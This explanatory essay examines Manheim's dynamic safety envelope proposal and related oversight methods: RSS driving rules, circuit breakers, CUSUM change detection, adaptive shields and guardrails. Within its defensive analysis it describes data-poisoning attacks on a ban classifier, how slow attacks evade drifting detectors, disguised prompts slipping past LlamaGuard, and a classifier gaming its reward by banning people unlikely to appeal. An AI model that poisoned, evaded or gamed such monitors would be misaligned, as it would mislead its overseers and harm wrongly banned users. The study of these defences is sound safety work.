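# David Manheim's Dynamic Safety Envelopes: A Proposal for Overseeing Learned AI Systems

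## Why people cannot supervise fast systems, and two existing ways to limit them

David Manheim founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a research and advocacy organisation in Israel, and leads its research and policy work. In November 2018 he posted *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, a three-page paper on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples how to behave instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The paper proposed that a program too fast for people to supervise should act freely inside limits that a separate system sets and maintains by analysing current conditions. People would review and revise those limits at their own pace. The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and Manheim wrote that he knew of no existing system of this kind.

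The policy system is the program that chooses the actions, such as a car's driving software or a classifier that bans accounts on a social network. A safety envelope is the set of limits around that system, and Manheim proposes a dynamic safety envelope, whose limits change with conditions.

### The trouble with a human in the loop

A common way to guard against an unreliable machine is to keep a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, or can correct it, before it takes effect. Manheim accepts that learned systems need people. An attacker can craft an input, called an "adversarial example", that the system misinterprets, and a system trained under one set of conditions may not detect when those conditions change. But learned systems run orders of magnitude faster than people, often cost far less and make better use of large data sets. An operator who makes the system wait for a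 person gives up most of these advantages, which are the reasons for using it. Manheim argues that an organisation content to work at human speed has little reason to use AI and could simply automate a menu of pre-defined choices.

Manheim takes the point partly from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who wrote the report *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the think tank Center for a New American Security. Danzig expected the American military to lose control of some of what it builds, and judged humans in the loop to be "of little and declining benefit". Manheim quotes Danzig's comparison of decision-makers to riders on powerful beasts they can barely assess, crossing ground they cannot see.

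Danzig's case also rests on people's dependence on machines for information. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with him, points out that commanders now see a battle mostly through screens, after computers have combined the sensor data. A person who gets all the facts from a machine cannot independently check it. In 2003 a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died. On Air France 447, by contrast, a sensor fault switched off the autopilot, and the pilot who suddenly had full manual control stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Neither machine was a learned system, so the two cases are evidence about people working with automation in general. They also suggest that giving people more time is a limited remedy,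 because a reviewer with a week to decide still depends on the machine if it selects the evidence.

Engineers have since made the same complaint about civilian systems. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that traditional safety engineering relies on handing control back to a responsible person, which is impossible with automatic emergency braking because it must react faster than any human can. The military argument is still being made too. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, bases it on how poorly anyone understands the inner workings of AI. The dilemma is much weaker where a decision can wait. Close cooperation between person and machine produced the strongest chess for a time, and Manheim rules it out only where the two must interact in real time.

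He also narrows the kind of machine he has in mind. Following earlier work he did with colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, he distinguishes three levels of automation:

- direct automation, which executes pre-defined actions;
- machine learning and narrow AI, which act on their own within a rigidly defined domain;
- general AI, which understands its context and decides accordingly.

Manheim's paper covers only narrow machine learning. In 2018, he thought simple automation was insufficient for the tasks at issue and general AI was not yet possible.

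Manheim first considers two drastic solutions. One is to build systems that never fail in these ways, but he cites a proof by Shafahi and colleagues that in at least some cases nobody can rule out adversarial examples. The other is uploaded human minds that might one day run fast enough to keep up, which he regards as science fiction. The remaining, practical option is to limit what the system may do, which engineers and market regulators were each already doing.

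### A limit with a proof: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Manheim takes his model of a good limit from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe distances based on the physics of braking. They wanted a proof of safety because road testing could not give them enough assurance. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours, so showing statistically that a robotic car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again.

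The simplest RSS rule is not to hit the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

where

- d is the distance from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car;
- v is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that response time;
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
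- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car assumes the front car capable of.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, assuming, pessimistically, that it was speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the fourth subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the total is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 m before it brakes and 84.5 m while braking; the front car stops in 39.1 m. The safe gap is therefore about 58 m. Other assumptions about the brakes give quite different answers:

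| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Least braking by the rear car | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 53 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 58 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 66 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 86 m |
| unlimited | 4 m/s² | 97 m |

Suppose the rear car follows the rule and keeps a 58 m gap, but the front car brakes harder than the rule allows for, at 10 m/s². The gap is then about 8 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits the stopped front car at roughly 28 km/h.

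A braking rate of 10 m/s² is also plausible. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) notes that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can, because owners fit better brakes and tyres. Regulators still have to pick a number. Like RSS, the safety model under UN Regulation No. 157 needs an assumption about how hard the other car can brake. As *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements it, the model assumes 7 m/s².

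To extend the guarantee from one moment to a whole trip, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors add a rule for what happens when the gap becomes too small. For ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Since the gap was safe until that moment, the formula guarantees enough room, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. The car can run this calculation separately for each neighbouring car and obey the strictest result, which requires little computation.

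RSS guarantees that a car that responds properly will not hit the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. If every road user kept to the full set of rules and assumptions, there would be no collisions. RSS does not guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only way to rule out being boxed in is to stay off the road.

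RSS also doesn't specify how the car should drive. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into conditions that someone can check. This attracted Manheim because the policy system can be opaque as long as the car stays inside the envelope.

Outside researchers have checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. The model compiles to code that keeps the proved properties, so researchers can compare it with simulated driving. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula fails in some cases, and added a term to cover them. The original formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, which is enough when the front car has the better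 brakes. If the front car can brake at only 5 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car closes by about 2.9 m before it slows to the front car's speed, so the cars would collide if they started any closer than that.

They worried more about the inputs, because ice, slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes all change how fast a car can stop, and the car cannot measure most of them exactly. A gap long enough for an icy hill would be far too long on a dry, flat road, and few people would want a car that always kept it. They proposed dividing driving conditions into small, strictly bounded regions and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty would be whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in. The difficulty persists, and *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values matched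 to average human driving were too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones.

RSS is nonetheless in commercial use. Mobileye says in its annual report for 2025 that RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. The company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of that year, and it plans to use RSS in products that don't need an attentive driver. Researchers also use the rules widely, although *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative.

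IEEE (2022), the engineering standards body, published IEEE 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. A 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. The working group excludes perception errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### A limit without a model: market circuit breakers

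All of this depends on knowing how cars brake. No comparable equation describes a stock market or a social network, but Manheim's second example, the circuit breaker, doesn't need one. It is a preset rule that halts trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause. Manheim considers this assurance much weaker than a proof, and notes that circuit breakers have not ended momentum ignition, in which a trader sets off a price movement so that other firms' algorithms will follow it.

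The US market-wide circuit breaker measures falls in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the day. People revise these thresholds. The present ones replaced an earlier set in 2013, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes as falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index.

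The breaker has rarely tripped. The broker moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one market-wide halt before 2020, in October 1997, and four in March 2020, all at the lowest level. None of the four days in March had a second halt. The pause may have calmed traders, or the selling may have eased on its own. We can't tell which, because nobody can observe the same day without a halt.

China had a worse experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the scheme after four days of trading. The suspected cause is what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so push the price towards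 the threshold. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly. Two days are too few to establish how much of the selling the rule caused, but they do show that traders can plan around a limit, whereas a car's braking distance stays the same whether or not other drivers know the formula.

Manheim treats the circuit breaker as a fixed barrier, which is too simple for single American stocks. Under the "limit up-limit down" rule, trades must stay within a band around the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. With a 5 per cent band, a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105; if the average falls to $96, the band runs from $91.20 to $100.80.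 A slow fall may therefore not trigger a pause even when a sudden fall of the same size would. The limit already adjusts to current conditions automatically, at a width that people chose beforehand. However, it cannot distinguish a panic from a justified fall on bad news, because it is based only on recent prices.

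## Manheim's proposal: limits learned from data and revised by people

A price band that follows a five-minute average reflects one fact about the market. Manheim wanted a limit that draws on much broader evidence. He expected it to give less assurance than the proofs behind RSS, but to fit the situation better than a circuit breaker. The mechanism has five steps:

1. The policy system acts at machine speed, without asking anyone, as long as it stays inside the envelope.
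2. A separate automated system monitors the data for signs that conditions have changed.
3. If it finds one, the policy system stops, or carries on without learning from the suspect data.
4. People review the change with the help of other automated analyses.
5. They revise the envelope if the new conditions call for it.

The central idea is that the envelope can change much more slowly than the policy system acts. The people who revise it only have to keep up with changes in conditions, not with individual decisions as a human in the loop would. Suppose a social network's classifier judges 100,000 accounts a day. At 30 seconds per account, checking them would take 833 hours, or about 100 people working full time. If conditions change once a month, a small team can spend days on each change.

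This works only if the team has time to act before the harm occurs. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) list speed mismatch, where the damage is done before anyone can understand the problem and react, as one of the main ways supervision fails.

### A classifier that an attacker teaches to ban the wrong people

Manheim's example is a classifier that detects automated propaganda and bans the accounts behind it. It learns from live data, so it is exposed to data poisoning, in which an attacker feeds it examples chosen to distort what it learns. The attacker runs bots that the classifier will correctly flag, but controls what their messages say. If the bots copy the favourite phrases of a group of activists, the classifier may treat those phrases as marks of propaganda and ban the activists too. The early bans are all correct, so a person checking them one by one would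 approve them all and miss the attack.

Attackers were already trying similar things. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let such emails through. Other attackers wanted to harm a target, as in Manheim's example. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app-store rankings. Bursztein advises companies never to let user feedback lead directly to a penalty.

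### Detecting the change

Manheim proposes to catch the poisoning with change-point detection, a family of statistical methods that signal when the process producing a stream of data has changed. He doesn't choose a particular method. A standard one is the cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

where

- z_t is the reading at time t, measured in standard deviations above its normal average;
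- S_t is a running total, which starts at zero;
- k is an allowance that the rule subtracts from every reading;
- h is the alarm threshold.

In normal conditions the readings average zero, so subtracting the allowance tends to lower the total. The total can't fall below zero, so low readings during a quiet week can't offset high readings during a later attack. If the average reading rises above k and stays there, the total climbs. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, recommends setting k to half the shift that the operator wants to catch. For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule detects a shift of that size sooner on average.

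Suppose the network counts, every hour, how many flagged messages contain phrases that are common among ordinary users. The count normally averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. An attack raises the average to 220, a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the first ten hours of the attack might look like this:

| Hour | Count | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
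| 2 | 208 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 238 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 216 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 198 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 232 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 226 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 214 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 230 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 224 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

None of these counts would look alarming alone, since even the highest is less than two standard deviations above normal, but the total passes 5 in the tenth hour.

A ten-hour delay is typical, since tables from SAS, a maker of statistical software, give an average of 10.4 readings for this shift and these settings. When nothing has changed, the rule gives a false alarm every 931 readings on average, or about every 39 days. It detects only rises, so an operator who also wants to detect falls must run a mirror-image rule beside it. Together, the two rules give a false alarm about every 465 readings, or 19 days.

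The choice of h sets the balance between false alarms and delay. For the one-sided rule with hourly readings, the SAS tables give:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 hours (14 days) | 8.4 hours |
| 5 | 931 hours (39 days) | 10.4 hours |
| 6 | 2,553 hours (106 days) | 12.4 hours |

Raising h by one makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but adds two hours of delay. A classifier that bans 1,000 accounts an hour will ban another 2,000 before anyone looks. Weaker attacks also take much longer to detect. With h at 5, a shift of half a standard deviation takes 38 hours.

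Taking a reading every minute would not cut the delay to ten minutes, because counts over a minute are much noisier relative to the shift. If the minutes are independent, a shift of one standard deviation in the hourly count is a shift of only about 0.13 standard deviations in the minute count.

All these figures assume that readings are independent, but on a social network one busy hour usually follows another. In an example from Bourazas, half of each reading's deviation from normal carries over to the next, and a rule designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and monitor only departures from it, so the detector depends on a good description of normal behaviour.

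### Responding to an alarm

Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection in general as a form of oversight. They say it prevents harm only when it comes with a means of control, so that a person or an automated system can act on the alarm.

Manheim's 2018 paper offers two such means. The classifier could stop and wait for review, which protects the activists but leaves real propaganda bots active. Or it could exclude the suspect data from its training set and keep banning accounts based on what it had already learned. In that case the operator also has to deal with the ten hours of poisoned messages that arrived before the alarm. The cumulative-sum rule helps because the change probably began just after the running total was last at zero. In the example that is hour 1, so the operator would discard everything from then on and, if the classifier had already learned from those messages, restore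 an earlier version of it.

Manheim adds a fixed rule to the envelope that bars the classifier from suspending certain types of account without human review. He doesn't list these types, but election candidates and news organisations would be obvious choices. The rule protects these accounts even when the detector misses an attack. It puts a human back in the loop, but only for the few decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

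### Telling an attack from a general change

Bots also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to poisoning. An election campaign, for example, will change what they post on every network at once. Manheim therefore suggests that reviewers check whether the same change appears in other data sources. If it appears in many of them, it is probably part of a broader shift and not an attack on one classifier.

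For the comparison, Manheim cites Mei (2010), *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*. Mei's method keeps a cumulative sum for each stream, adds these sums together and raises an alarm when the total is too large. It suits cases where nobody knows beforehand which streams an event will affect.

Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, tested this method on 100 simulated streams. Each affected stream shifted by one standard deviation, and they set every threshold to give one false alarm per 5,000 readings. They compared the sum with a rule that looks only at the largest total, and with a compromise that counts only the part of each total above a cut-off. The average delays, in readings, were:

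| Streams affected | Largest total | Sum of totals | Sum above a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 52.1 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

The sum detects a change in all 100 streams after two readings, because weak evidence from each adds up quickly. It takes 52 readings to detect a change in a single stream, because random variation in the other 99 hides it. If an operator ran both rules, a quick alarm from the sum would suggest a general shift, and an alarm from the largest total alone would suggest a local one.

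Even using the largest total, the operator needs 23 readings to detect a shift in a single stream, compared with about ten when watching only that stream. Any of the 100 streams can produce a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise from 5 to about 11. The delay matters less in Manheim's scheme, where the comparison comes after the classifier's own detector has raised an alarm and people have time to look.

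A local change does not prove an attack, because the network may have redesigned its sign-up page and so changed which bots get in. An attacker who poisoned several networks at once would also produce what looks like a general shift. Mei designed the method to detect an event quickly, but reviewers still have to explain it. They would also need data from other networks, which competitors may not want to share.

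### Keeping safety separate from policy

An operator could instead train one system both to do its job and to stay safe. Manheim expects balancing the two goals this way to produce perverse results. Suppose a network rewards its classifier for every bot it bans and penalises it for every wrongful ban that is discovered. The classifier could score well by banning people who rarely appeal, because few of those mistakes would be discovered. Manheim therefore proposes building the safety system separately and giving the policy system no access to it.

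Separation is harder to maintain when the policy system learns from live data. If the envelope blocks some of the classifier's bans and the classifier later trains on the record of blocked bans, it will learn where the limits are without access to the safety system. The operator would also have to keep that record out of the training data.

Separation also allows someone other than the operator to set the limits, and Manheim suggests a government regulator or an industry consortium. A traffic authority, for instance, could set the safe distances for self-driving cars, so the public would not have to rely on each manufacturer's judgment of what is safe. For the account-banning classifier, a consortium has a practical advantage because its members could pool the data needed for the comparison across networks.

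Regulators have since set a limit of this kind for cars, though without learning. The United Nations (2020) adopted Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping in June 2020, and 57 parties now apply it. The text, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front, equal to the car's speed multiplied by a time gap that regulators fix for each speed. For example, a gap of 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s would mean 30 metres. The distance changes as the car speeds up or slows down, but only people can change the time gap set for each speed.

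Agreeing on such numbers would be harder for online speech than for following distances. A stricter envelope would silence fewer innocent people but leave more propaganda online, and the members of a consortium may well disagree about which harm is worse. Manheim concedes that such joint decisions have drawbacks and affect how cautious the envelope is.

### Limits and gaps

Manheim presents the scheme as a stopgap that could make systems marginally safer, but without a guarantee or even a high probability of safety. He rules it out for general AI at or above human level, because a system that is aware of its constraints can plan ways around them. Writing seven years later, Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems, but warn against relying on either oversight or control for many of the autonomous systems that developers propose to build.

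Manheim knew of no complete example in 2018 of an envelope that a separate system learns and people revise, but some of the parts were already in use. Bursztein describes how Google's anomaly detection picked up a wave of people mining cryptocurrency on its cloud computers in late 2017, because mining sharply changes a machine's pattern of use. He also advises companies to have a way to halt their classifiers while engineers investigate.

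The largest gap in the proposal is how a system would learn such an envelope. In the account-banning example, the detector is a statistical test and people choose the fixed rule. Manheim writes of training systems to approximate a safe envelope, but doesn't say what data they would train on or what they would optimise. He thinks the answer depends on the domain, and acknowledges that most domains have no good model of safe behaviour. Without one, somebody would have to supply examples of safe and unsafe conditions, and the most dangerous conditions are likely to be the rarest in the data.

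Manheim also doesn't say what error rates would be acceptable. He and Homewood later suggested a simple measure that multiplies the share of risks a method covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of detected failures that people then correct. If those shares were 90, 80 and 90 per cent, the method would deal with about 65 per cent of the problem, which might be enough for filtering spam but hardly for driving cars.

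It is also unclear who is responsible if a regulator sets the envelope and the policy system does harm while staying inside it. The regulator and the operator can each blame the other, since one set the limit and the other ran the system. Manheim proposes dividing the work between them but doesn't say how liability would be divided.

Finally, he says little about what should happen while people are reviewing an alarm. A car on a motorway can't just stop, as a classifier can. Regulation No. 157 requires a car to restore its following distance at the next opportunity if another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. Manheim offers no equivalent for systems that have to keep running. Much then depends on whether people can undo the harm afterwards, which Manheim and Homewood treat as the main limit on any review after the event. A bank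 can often reverse a fraudulent payment. A social network can restore a banned account, but if the ban fell in the last week of an election campaign, the owner has lost the chance to speak before the vote.

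## Can a learned limit be trusted?

Nobody appears to have tested Manheim's full design. The evidence comes from similar devices, which learn a limit on another system and often adjust it as conditions change. Most lack the people who would review and revise the limits in his scheme, so their results support only part of the proposal.

### Learning a limit and keeping it current

In 2022 Rueß and Burton wrote that engineers still knew very little about constructing safety envelopes systematically. They also thought envelopes would need continual adaptation, because operating conditions, hazards and ideas of acceptable risk change.

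A simpler device, the shield, already existed. It checks a learned system's proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety rule. Alshiekh and colleagues described the technique in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* in 2018, the year of Manheim's paper. Such methods often depend on the physics of the situation staying the same. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues built a shield that does not, in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025).

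They used simulated robots that learn by trial and error to reach a target, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. Gravity, friction, mass and other properties changed from one run to the next. For the simpler of their two robots, varying these properties more than doubled the total number of violations by six existing algorithms, even though the algorithms received the true values.

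The shield has no access to those values, and works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, it acts freely.
2. Otherwise the policy system proposes several actions.
3. A model predicts where each action would lead. It keeps refitting itself to the robot's recent movements, so it can adjust to a slippery floor, for instance.
4. The shield subtracts a safety margin from each predicted clearance and picks one of the best actions that still have some clearance left. If none has, it picks the least bad.

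The margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that bounds a model's next error using its recent ones. Kwon and colleagues wanted errors to exceed the bound only 2 per cent of the time. With 100 past errors, the basic method ranks them from smallest to largest and takes the 99th as the bound. The shield subtracts this bound from the predicted clearance twice, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's, so the limit tightens when predictions get worse. For example, if an action should leave a clearance of 0.3, the shield accepts it when the bound is 0.1 but rejects it if the floor changes and the bound grows to 0.2.

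They also prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where

- δ is the share of errors that exceed the bound;
- ε is the share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action.

If δ is 2 per cent and ε is 5 per cent, violations could occur on up to 6.9 per cent of steps. The proof assumes that the error bound stays accurate as conditions change, which is the hardest thing to ensure.

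The measured results are mixed. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training penalty that steers the policy system away from risky actions. With one of the base algorithms, the shares of steps with a violation late in training were:

| Robot and task | Base algorithm | With the penalty | With the penalty and the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 13.4% | 2.2% | 2.0–4.3% |
| Point, button | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.7–3.1% |
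| Car, goal | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.4–3.8% |
| Car, circle | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.9–1.5% |

The ranges cover different numbers of proposed actions. The penalty alone produced the largest improvement, and the shield clearly added to it only for the car driving in a circle. These averages come from three training runs, so small differences mean little. The shield may matter more in unfamiliar conditions. In tests with physics outside the training range and, in most tasks, extra hazards, the penalty and shield together kept violations low with little loss of performance, although the rival algorithms again had access to the true values. All the tests were simulations, and the shield updated itself at every step without human review.

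Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried a self-updating limit for language models. Their guardrail is a small model that screens users' requests before they reach a larger one, such as a customer-service assistant. They had found that fixed guardrails often miss new attacks. LlamaGuard, a well-known fixed guardrail, blocked 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12 to 50 per cent when they disguised the requests, depending on which of three methods they used.

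AdaptiveGuard measures how far a request lies from those in its training data, and flags it if it is farther out than 99 per cent of them. Each flag triggers an update to a small part of the model. In a test with 1,050 disguised harmful requests and 954 plainly worded ones, it caught 95.5 per cent of the disguised requests, and 96.8 per cent of its flags were correct. It typically needed two updates to reach its best performance against a new disguise, compared with four for LlamaGuard under the same procedure. The updates did little harm to its performance on plainly worded requests, where it then scored 85 per cent on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80 per cent for LlamaGuard.

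More than half the requests in that test were disguised attacks, far more than in normal use. The figures imply about 33 mistaken flags among the 954 plainly worded requests, or 3.5 per cent. At that rate, if one request in a thousand were an attack, 10,000 requests would produce about 350 mistaken flags and only ten correct ones.

This matters because the guardrail learns from the requests it flags. In the experiments, every update used a known attack. In normal use, if the guardrail treated every flagged request as harmful, it would mostly learn to block unusual but harmless requests. An attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests in the style of some group of customers, much as in Manheim's account-banning example. A person checking the updates might notice, but Yang and colleagues designed the system to avoid relying on manual review.

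*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Manheim's separation of fast and slow changes. It used two safeguards to protect AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. A set of written rules, permissions and lessons changed after every task, while a trained model that judges risky actions changed only after 512 tasks. With both safeguards updating, 14.0 per cent of 1,024 tasks ended unsafely, compared with 24.1 per cent for the best rival method and 28.4 per cent when both safeguards stayed fixed. The agents also completed more tasks, so the safeguards did not improve safety simply by blocking more actions. Updating only the written rules reduced unsafe outcomes to 18.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from the fast safeguard.

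Both kinds of update were automatic. After each task, the system received a label from the benchmark for whether the outcome had been safe. A company running real agents would need another source for those labels, most obviously people.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which people have a clearer role. Experts decide which states are unsafe, and the monitor learns from past runs how likely each state is to lead to another. It intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving scenarios, it gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning at a setting that produced no false alarms. In household tasks, prompting the agent again cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and preserved 80 per cent of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

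This division of labour partly fills the gap in Manheim's account of how a system would learn an envelope. It does not show that people can revise the envelope in time, because a team cannot investigate in 16 seconds, even though a car can brake in that time.

### Noticing a slow attack

Manheim's scheme needs an alarm before anyone reviews anything. In the account-banning example, the cumulative-sum rule took about ten hours to detect an attack that added 20 messages an hour. A patient attacker can add fewer. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average delay:

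N ≈ (e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

where

- N is the average number of readings before an alarm;
- a is the allowance k minus the shift, in standard deviations (if a is zero, N is about b²);
- b is the threshold h plus 1.166.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, as before, the delays for hourly readings are roughly:

| Extra messages per hour | Shift in standard deviations | Hours before an alarm | Extra messages sent by then |
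|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 210 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 38 | 380 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 140 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 415 | 830 |

The slower the attack, the more poisoned messages get through before the alarm sounds. At two extra messages an hour, the alarm takes 17 days, and reviewers could easily mistake it for one of the false alarms they get every 39 days.

Tuning the rule to small shifts, with k = 0.125 and h = 12.9, keeps false alarms as rare as before and lets the rule detect five extra messages an hour in about 81 hours instead of 140. But it then takes 15 hours instead of ten to detect 20 extra messages an hour. The operator could run both versions and accept more false alarms.

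A worse problem arises if the network keeps updating what counts as normal. Suppose it compares each hour with the average of the past week, and each day the attacker raises the flow by one message an hour. The weekly average lags about three and a half days behind, so on average the count is at most about 3.5 messages above it, which is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. After 100 days the count has risen from 200 to 300 an hour and the attacker has sent about 120,000 messages. The rule would raise an alarm roughly every ten days, instead of every five or six weeks, but each time the reviewers would find only a tiny departure from the previous week.

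One defence is to keep a fixed reference as well. An alarm based on the original average of 200 would detect the same attack within about two weeks. Ordinary growth would set it off too, so someone has to decide when to accept a new reference. Slow human review suits this decision, because a person comparing monthly averages can see a rise that hardly shows from week to week.

The envelope can also limit the damage done before anyone notices. A classifier that bans 1,000 accounts an hour could ban 140,000 during a 140-hour delay. If the envelope allowed only 100 bans an hour among long-established accounts, at most 14,000 of those accounts would be banned. However, attackers could then buy old accounts to keep more of their bots running. The network could also monitor how many bans are overturned on appeal. Attackers would find it harder to hide wrongful bans from this check, but it would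 detect them only after people had lost their accounts.

### Whether slow review is oversight

Manheim called his 2018 proposal a form of oversight, but under the definitions he later adopted with Homewood, much of it is control. They use "control" for technical and operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that either take place afterwards or belong to management and policy, and that detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to prevent the next one.

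By these definitions, the limits on the classifier count as control, while the change detector and the review count as oversight. Manheim and Homewood call such detection passive, because nobody watches continuously, and preventive, because a person can step in after an alarm. Stepping in requires a means of control, so the review in the 2018 scheme prevents harm only if the classifier has stopped or the existing limits hold while people investigate.

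The later paper keeps the earlier one's central point that people cannot approve every decision a fast system makes. It adds that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined output provides only a "veneer of human oversight". Some systems work safely without such a person. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can specify in advance its limits for every relevant situation.

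Manheim and Homewood are more pessimistic about systems whose surroundings change. Control theory requires a known system and enough feedback, and they write that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or nobody has constrained what the system may do. But Manheim intended the dynamic envelope for changing conditions. The two positions are compatible only if people can work out what the new conditions are before the system does serious harm, which takes much more than noticing that something has changed.

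They also doubt that more review always helps. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first one overlooked, but not a type of failure that neither of them understands. Feedback can also hide errors. They cite predictive policing, where software that sends officers to a district can lead them to record more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. A ban could have a similar effect, because once the classifier has removed the activists, it no longer receives the ordinary messages that would show they were not bots.

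A safeguard can also stop working when people use the system differently. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This assumes that someone will notice, which may not be true of a delivery vehicle with nobody inside. A classifier that stops and waits for review also assumes that someone will notice. An organisation under pressure to keep its service running has a reason to shorten the wait.

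They go further in warning about "unknown unknown" risks in the most advanced AI systems. If nobody can identify a risk beforehand, it is doubtful whether oversight and control are enough. A change detector has the same problem on a small scale, because somebody has to choose what it measures. If it counts phrases in flagged messages, it will miss an attack that works through profile pictures.

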